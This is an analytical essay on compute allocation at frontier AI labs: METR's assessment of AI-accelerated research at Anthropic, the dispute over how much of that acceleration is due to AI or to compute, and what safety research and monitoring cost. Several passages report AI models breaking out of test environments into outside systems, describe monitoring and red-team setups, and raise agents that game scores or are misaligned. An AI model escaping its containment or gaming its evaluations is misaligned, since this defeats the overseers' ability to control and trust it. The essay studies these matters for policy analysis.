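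In exchange for this access, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

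METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR is less certain about the underlying improvement than about the scores, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look too large, while more recent gains from automation could make it look too small.

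METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, Infobae reports. Its staff also think that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. They are confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of them, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

That makes the remaining task harder for AI. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from larger training runs, and this half continued at its old pace. The other half would then have to speed up 2.8 times for overall progress to reach 1.9 times its old pace. With an exponent of 0.55 and no extra compute for experiments, researchers would need to be about 6.5 times as productive.

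In informal polls, staff using the best internal model claimed an average gain of about twelvefold. With compute fixed, a twelvefold gain in labour should make research almost four times as fast if the exponent is 0.55, but only twice as fast if the elasticity is 0.5. An optimist about AI could therefore accept the polls and conclude that compute is a severe limit, but the simpler explanation is that the polls are wrong. METR treats them as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

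METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, according to thezvi. The finding doesn't contradict the researcher who said that compute was holding them back, because a lab can keep making progress while short of compute, as the imaginary lab with 100 units did.

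### How much of the acceleration was due to compute?

Tadepalli objects that METR may have given AI the credit for chips. He accepts that AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, but argues that the company then had a reason to give them more compute. If AI multiplies the output of a fixed research staff by K, and v is the value of progress and r the price of compute, the company wants to maximise

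v × (K × labour)^0.55 × compute^0.45 − r × compute

It should add compute until the next unit is worth exactly its price:

0.45 × v × (K × labour)^0.55 ÷ compute^0.55 = r

If K doubles, compute must also double to keep the two sides equal. The best amount of compute therefore rises in proportion to K, and so does progress, because K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

When K is 2, the researchers' higher productivity alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast. Doubling compute contributes another factor of 1.37, for a combined factor of 2. Measured in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, AI accounts for 55% of the joint gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to compute, and the remaining 20% to other causes.

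METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as a cause, but compute for experiments could still be one. Tadepalli's argument fills that gap, but it relies on a theory of what Anthropic should have done rather than a record of what it did.

His theory assumes that Anthropic could get more research compute at a constant price, but the company had to pay much more for short-term capacity than for its long contracts, and any chip it moved to research was one it couldn't use for customers. If each additional unit costs more than the last, the company will add less compute than it would at a constant price, and more of the credit should go to AI.

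| Rise in the cost of the next unit when compute doubles | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 100% | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

These figures use Tadepalli's exponents and his assumption that AI and compute together explain 80% of the acceleration. His headline claim that AI's share is below 50% fails if the cost rises by more than about 15% per doubling, which doesn't seem like much in a year of shortages. His broader point holds up better, because compute keeps a substantial share even when costs rise steeply. That share would be larger if labour and compute were harder to substitute for each other than the simple formula assumes. In that case, according to Barlark, AI's share of the joint gain stays below 75% even if the cost quadruples with each doubling.

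The split also depends on the exponents. If labour's exponent is 0.8, AI gets 80% of the joint gain and 64% of the whole acceleration. Tadepalli replies that labs spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests labour's exponent is below 0.55. That inference holds only if companies can buy both inputs freely and choose well.

Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips to its researchers. For 80% of the joint gain to be due to AI, the company would need to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe because Anthropic must think about its compute every month. He is probably right that managers noticed the change, but lead times could still have kept them from acting on it.

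Anthropic's published costs allow a rough check of Tadepalli's argument. Research compute was already growing before October 2025, so it can explain an acceleration only if its growth sped up. Anthropic's spending suggests that its total compute grew faster in the year to the third quarter of 2026 than in 2025, but more slowly than in 2024. These totals also combine experiments with training, serving customers and the staff's own use of Claude. They are compatible with Tadepalli's argument but give it little support.

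Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If AI hadn't improved, Anthropic would have had no reason to buy the extra research compute in Tadepalli's model, so it is reasonable to credit AI with the whole joint gain. METR may have done this, as Tadepalli acknowledges. But AI alone would have produced a smaller speedup if the company's research compute had been frozen. Tadepalli cares about how large that speedup would be because he thinks the answer supports regulations that restrict research compute.

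For a speedup of the current size, the elasticity makes little difference to progress. If AI doubles researchers' productivity and research compute stays fixed, progress rises by 38% with an elasticity of 0.5, by 46% with an elasticity of 1, and by 52% with Whitfill and Wu's 2.58. METR's interval is too wide to tell these results apart. A tenfold gain in productivity would multiply progress by 2.0, 3.5 and 5.1 respectively, so compute could limit AI research over the next few years much more tightly than anyone can show from the past year's results.

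## Does a shortage of compute decide which safety research gets done?

Safety researchers at a frontier developer try to keep AI systems from causing harm and to make them do what people intend, which is called alignment. They share chips with the researchers who make models more capable. Much of their work brings in no revenue, so it would be an obvious cut when compute is short. OpenAI promised its safety researchers a large portion of its compute, but several people who knew their work say the researchers never got it.

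### A fifth of which compute?

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up that researcher's work. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike called this "not a small amount" in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

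It could have become a small amount, depending on what the promise meant. This table shows safety's share of the fleet under three readings of the promise, assuming for illustration that the fleet triples every year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet, reserved for four years | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
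| One year's output of a fifth of the 2023 fleet, spread over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

In the last row, safety researchers use the same amount of compute each year, equal to 5% of the 2023 fleet. By the fourth year the fleet is 27 times as large, so their share has fallen to about 0.2% (5% ÷ 27). A fifth of the fleet each year would have given them 40 times as much compute over the four years. OpenAI's real fleet grew faster than this, so the share represented by any fixed amount would have fallen faster too.

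In its July 2023 post, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured "to date", which seems to exclude compute it secured later. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of everything. Even so, companies order compute years ahead, so what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 may have included capacity that its suppliers would deliver in 2024 or 2025. If so, the promise amounted to more than a fifth of the chips then running.

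The team apparently didn't know what the 20% meant either. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate it. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

### Refused requests

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

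Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's researchers can ask for extra GPUs between the quarterly budgets, but these people said executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

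This doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The team existed for about ten months, so at 5% a year it was due only about 4%. If most of the compute was to come in the fourth year, it might have been due 1%. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. The company could have settled this by publishing its own count, but it didn't respond to Kahn's questions. The refusals are stronger evidence than the percentage, because executives turned down requests for more compute from a team that was still far below 20%.

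In a joint reply to Leike, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about controlling future ones. Kahn's account of the reply includes nothing about compute.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and the staff revolted until Altman returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. If these sources are right, a general shortage can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI didn't own fewer chips that winter, though demand from other teams and from customers may have risen. Another source said the team had been in trouble from the start, before the attempt to fire Altman, which would make office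 politics less important.

### How much does safety get in 2026?

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that has published what share of its research compute goes to safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that the public should be able to see how developers allocate their compute. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety in a sample week, July 13 to 20. Safety here includes alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). In research led by AI agents, safety's share was 12%.

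Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. But Anthropic picked the week and sorted the projects itself, and one week is a small sample when a single large training run can change the split.

The two percentages also imply that safety got a smaller share of the research that agents didn't lead. If agents led 30% of all research, measured by compute, then safety got only about 3.4% of the other 70%. Agents can't have led more than half, because 12% of half the compute would already account for the full 6% that went to safety. These calculations assume that Anthropic measured both figures in the same way. Large training runs may explain the lower share, since they use a great deal of compute and probably count almost entirely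 as capability work.

If safety got 6% of the $5.9 billion or more that Downing estimates for Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026, it got about $360 million in six months. That is roughly what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on all their research compute in a year. The fifth of its compute that OpenAI promised to safety was about 20,600 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, which would cost $360 million for a full year at $2 per chip-hour. So 6% at Anthropic in 2026 may pay for about twice as much safety work as 20% would have at OpenAI in 2023 in the same length of time, and better chips would widen the gap.

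Some researchers think safety should get far more. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Those budgets include salaries, so the target isn't directly comparable with a share of compute. Suppose a company spends 60% of its research budget on compute and 40% on staff. If safety gets 6% of the compute, it would need 74% of the salaries to reach a third of the budget. Anthropic is probably far below that, unless much of its research serves both safety and capabilities. The proposal is a judgement about priorities and doesn't establish how much compute safety researchers could use well.

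Percentages like these are also easy to manipulate. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, publish the split every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check it. They would count a job as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also helps safety. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's and removes the temptation to relabel a project that does a little of both. Each report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects from outside the capability category so readers could judge the labels.

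Dean and Larsen believe that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect a company secretly keeping half of its fleet on capability research. But if they mean 6% of all compute, the error would be as large as the entire share Anthropic reports for safety. An auditor could then confirm that a company had slowed its capability research, but not whether it had doubled its safety research.

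### What different kinds of safety work cost

Some safety research needs very little compute. Theorists need almost none, and a researcher who studies small models might use eight H100s for a month, which costs about $12,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A frontier developer can't plausibly refuse a request that small for lack of chips, although its system for allocating them may still be clumsy.

Interpretability research takes more compute as models grow. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) is a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to understand. The team trained them on versions of Gemma 2, a freely downloadable model. The largest version they covered in full has 9 billion parameters. The training took more than 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, or at least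 6 × 10²² FLOP. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that would cost only about $140,000, though this kind of training may well use chips less efficiently.

Storage added to the expense of chips. Gemma Scope saved about 20 pebibytes of the model's internal activity, which would cost around $450,000 a month to store at $20 per terabyte per month. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covered Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and required about 110 petabytes, five times as much. Anyone doing the same for the largest frontier models would need even more storage, and would first need access to those models.

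Long tests of AI agents are expensive mainly because researchers have to repeat them. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95

Some runs last more than a day. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's models got into outsiders' computer systems during exercises that lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic paid $22.50 per agent-hour for compute in an automated safety project described below. At that rate, 3,000 runs of 34 hours would cost about $2.3 million. Testers would have to pay this again for each new version of a model and for each additional behaviour that needs its own test.

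Safeguards that check a model's ordinary work can take far more compute, because they run on every request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes separate models that Anthropic trained to block dangerous requests and answers, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. These classifiers added 23.7% to the compute for inference. In early 2026, Anthropic described a new version that first checks the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic estimated that this version adds about 1%. Moving from 23.7% to 1% would let the company serve about 22% more customers with the same chips, so research on safeguards can also ease a shortage of compute.

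OpenAI's newer monitoring works in a similar way but uses more compute. Detectors that need little compute examine a model's internal activity token by token and pass anything suspicious to a series of increasingly powerful AI agents. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% applies to the inference OpenAI monitors, not to its whole fleet, and that the overhead varies a lot with the type of work.

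| Work | Scale | Rough compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small-model study | Eight H100s for a month | $12,000 |
| Interpretability tools for a mid-sized model | Gemma Scope, without storage | $140,000 |
| Search for one rare behaviour in a long agent task | 3,000 runs of 34 hours | $2.3 million |
| Monitoring | 20% on top of $1 billion of inference | $200 million |

All four costs are approximate, and the scale of the last two is invented. But they vary so much that a shortage can't affect all of this work equally. The $200 million in the last row could pay for more than a thousand projects the size of Gemma Scope.

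### Outsiders need access as well as chips

Safety researchers outside the companies, like most academics, have a tiny fraction of the companies' compute. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million for outside research. It offered grants of up to £1 million and Amazon cloud credits worth up to £5 million. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, £5 million rents roughly 250 to 370 H100s for a year. That is about 0.02% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, but enough to give 30 to 45 research groups eight chips each.

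Such a grant could support plenty of theory, small-model experiments and interpretability research on freely downloadable models. Tools like Gemma Scope reduce the compute needed, because DeepMind has already done the training and anyone can use the result. But outsiders can only pay to send questions to a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Extra compute wouldn't let them examine its internal activity, look at earlier versions, or find out how the company trained it.

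For that kind of research, permission matters more than chips. METR saw internal data at Anthropic that it could not have bought from any cloud company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that the company would give four outside organisations a secure place to work on its premises: METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and two groups that test AI models, Apollo Research and Transluce. They are to evaluate how well OpenAI's models are aligned and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. Anthropic has said that it will give embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

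This access reduces reviewers' independence. OpenAI's arrangement has rules for when assessors may publish and how disputes are settled, and METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions, also argued that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture, according to ETV Bharat. An outside researcher with 300 rented H100s can study what she likes and publish whenever she likes, though she may be limited to models well behind the frontier.

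### Agents as safety researchers

The Superalignment team planned to turn compute into safety research by automating the researchers. Anthropic tried a small version of this in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine Claude agents working in parallel on an open-ended safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared findings in a common forum and tried again. After 800 agent-hours in total, they had closed 97% of the performance gap that defined the task, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week.

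The agents' compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour. The two researchers worked perhaps 80 hours together, which at $200 an hour would have cost $16,000, so the agents did much better for a similar amount of money. At $2 per chip-hour, $18,000 buys 9,000 chip-hours. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply that in 27 seconds, so compute would hardly limit the number of such projects, and people would run short of time to check the results first.

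However, the problem suited agents well because they could try many ideas and keep whatever raised the score. Many safety questions have no such score. For example, researchers would like to know whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well when it has a real opportunity to do harm. An agent optimising a score for this might find a method that passes the test but fails in practice. The agents might also be misaligned themselves, which is why OpenAI's 2023 plan included testing the automated researcher before relying on it. The April result is encouraging about the cost of automated safety research, but it comes from one task that Anthropic chose.

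Anthropic now uses agents on a much larger scale. Soni reports that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. If 12% of them worked on safety, as the compute figures for July suggest, that is about 3,600 agents. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed. The comparison overstates the agents' contribution, since many of them may be doing routine work such as fixing code, but it gives some idea of how much labour a company can now get from its chips.

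The other 88% of the agents' research compute went to work that Anthropic counts as capability research. If agents double the output of both kinds of research, the ratio between them stays the same, but safety researchers have less time before the next model arrives. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, don't show whether agents speed up one kind more than the other, and proposes metrics that could. Safety's larger share of the compute for agent-led research at Anthropic is a hopeful sign, but it doesn't measure how much that research produces.

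### Where did the compute go during the pauses?

OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 averages about $1.9 billion every two weeks. If half of that went to research, as in 2025, and the paused training made up a tenth of the research spending (a guess), a two-week pause would have freed about $100 million of compute. That would pay for about seven weeks of safety research at the rate Anthropic spends on it.

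Some of OpenAI's compute clearly did go to safety in this period. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that the company continued training and testing at a smaller scale to check how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. The monitoring also needed chips. Xataka reports that OpenAI made it mandatory for reinforcement learning and tests with tools in any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of its newer model Astra. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute a job needs, it takes up about 17% of a fixed set of chips.

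By November, OpenAI was also using its own models to attack its defences. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the internet from inside the training system, or to contact agents OpenAI has isolated them from. The company also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, and it held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

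OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown of how it used the freed compute, so it's unclear where most of it went. The company had other good uses for the chips, such as serving customers or running research that it hadn't paused. Pausing one kind of training doesn't entitle safety researchers to the freed capacity, and they might not have been able to use it at short notice anyway, since large experiments take time to design.

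Anthropic saw no need to pause in August, Constantin reports, but the company disclosed in its prospectus that it had suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after its own models broke into outside systems. It also delayed the first stage of training for an advanced new model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft, according to The Indian Express. More chips wouldn't have prevented that delay. The company could presumably use the chips for something else in the meantime, but it hasn't published what.

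Even supporters of a deliberate slowdown don't expect safety to get most of the compute. In an invented example from Dean and Larsen, a slowdown cuts capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. About two-thirds of the freed compute goes to serving customers, whose share rises from about a fifth to 51%. Similarly, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to give companies a reason to shift resources away from the riskiest research if automated research crosses a danger threshold. Those resources would go to making automation safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI faster.

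Selling compute to customers lets a company earn money while it holds back on capability research. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. According to thezvi, who read the company's prospectus closely, Anthropic won't slow down alone, and it argues that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't automate AI research. So for now, competition gives it a reason to put any spare chips back into capability research.

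### Shortage or priorities?

The imaginary lab with 100 units shows why it is hard to separate these causes. Its four experiments use all 100 units, and managers value the lowest-ranked one at 0.8 per unit. A safety project needs only 5 units, but managers value it at 0.6 per unit, so they refuse it. With 105 units they would approve it, so the researcher who proposed it can fairly blame the shortage. But she could just as fairly blame the managers' priorities, because if they also counted the benefit to people outside the company, they might value the project at 3 per unit and approve it before anything else.

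More chips would help the safety researcher only if the lab stopped coming up with experiments it values more than hers. Suppose the lab expands from 100 to 125 units of compute, and someone thinks of a new capability experiment that needs 25 units and is worth 1.8 per unit. That experiment takes all the extra capacity, and the safety project still has to wait.

OpenAI's history suggests that a lab's priorities strongly affect which safety research gets compute. In 2023 and 2024, the company refused requests for compute from its Superalignment team of about 25 people. In 2026, when chips were by most accounts at least as scarce, it accepted a 20% overhead on a large amount of inference for monitoring. It had a much stronger reason to do so then, because its models had just attacked another company and it needed safeguards before it could resume training. A long-term project like the one Superalignment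 proposed might not do any better today, because no training run depends on its results.

Managers also find it easier to approve safety work that improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was OpenAI's main alignment technique in 2023. It trains a model to favour the kinds of answers people rate highly, which also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. A classifier that refuses fewer harmless requests keeps customers happy. Anthropic counts work that serves safety and capabilities equally as capability research, so its 6% figure leaves out some of the safety research for which it is easiest to get compute. The share for research that helps only safety could be lower than 6%, because some of the counted work may also help the product a little.

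A shortage of people may also limit safety research. A fifth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023 would have given each of the Superalignment team's 25 members more than 800 H100-equivalents, which they might have struggled to use well. OpenAI then lost many of its safety researchers. Fortune (2024) names eight more who left after Leike and Sutskever, including another co-founder, John Schulman. But refusing compute to a safety team can itself lead people to leave, so that fewer remain to ask for it. Leike gave the lack of compute as one of his reasons for resigning.

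A company can also give up things other than compute for safety. Critics of Anthropic point to its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarises Dario Amodei's answer, which lists very aggressive filters against biological misuse and the delay of Mythos among the company's costly choices. The 6% doesn't include the money Anthropic lost through these decisions. Some of them, including the Mythos delay, may also have had other motives, and Amodei acknowledges that people could suspect this of every item on his list.

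A shortage of compute is most likely to stop safety research that has to be done on frontier-scale models. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods would detect them. This takes little compute with a small model, but with a frontier model it might take a substantial part of the compute used for a large reinforcement-learning run. Most safety research can go ahead on very few chips if small models turn out to be misaligned in the same ways as large ones. But if dangerous behaviour appears only in the largest models, safety researchers will have to compete for compute with their company's most valuable projects.
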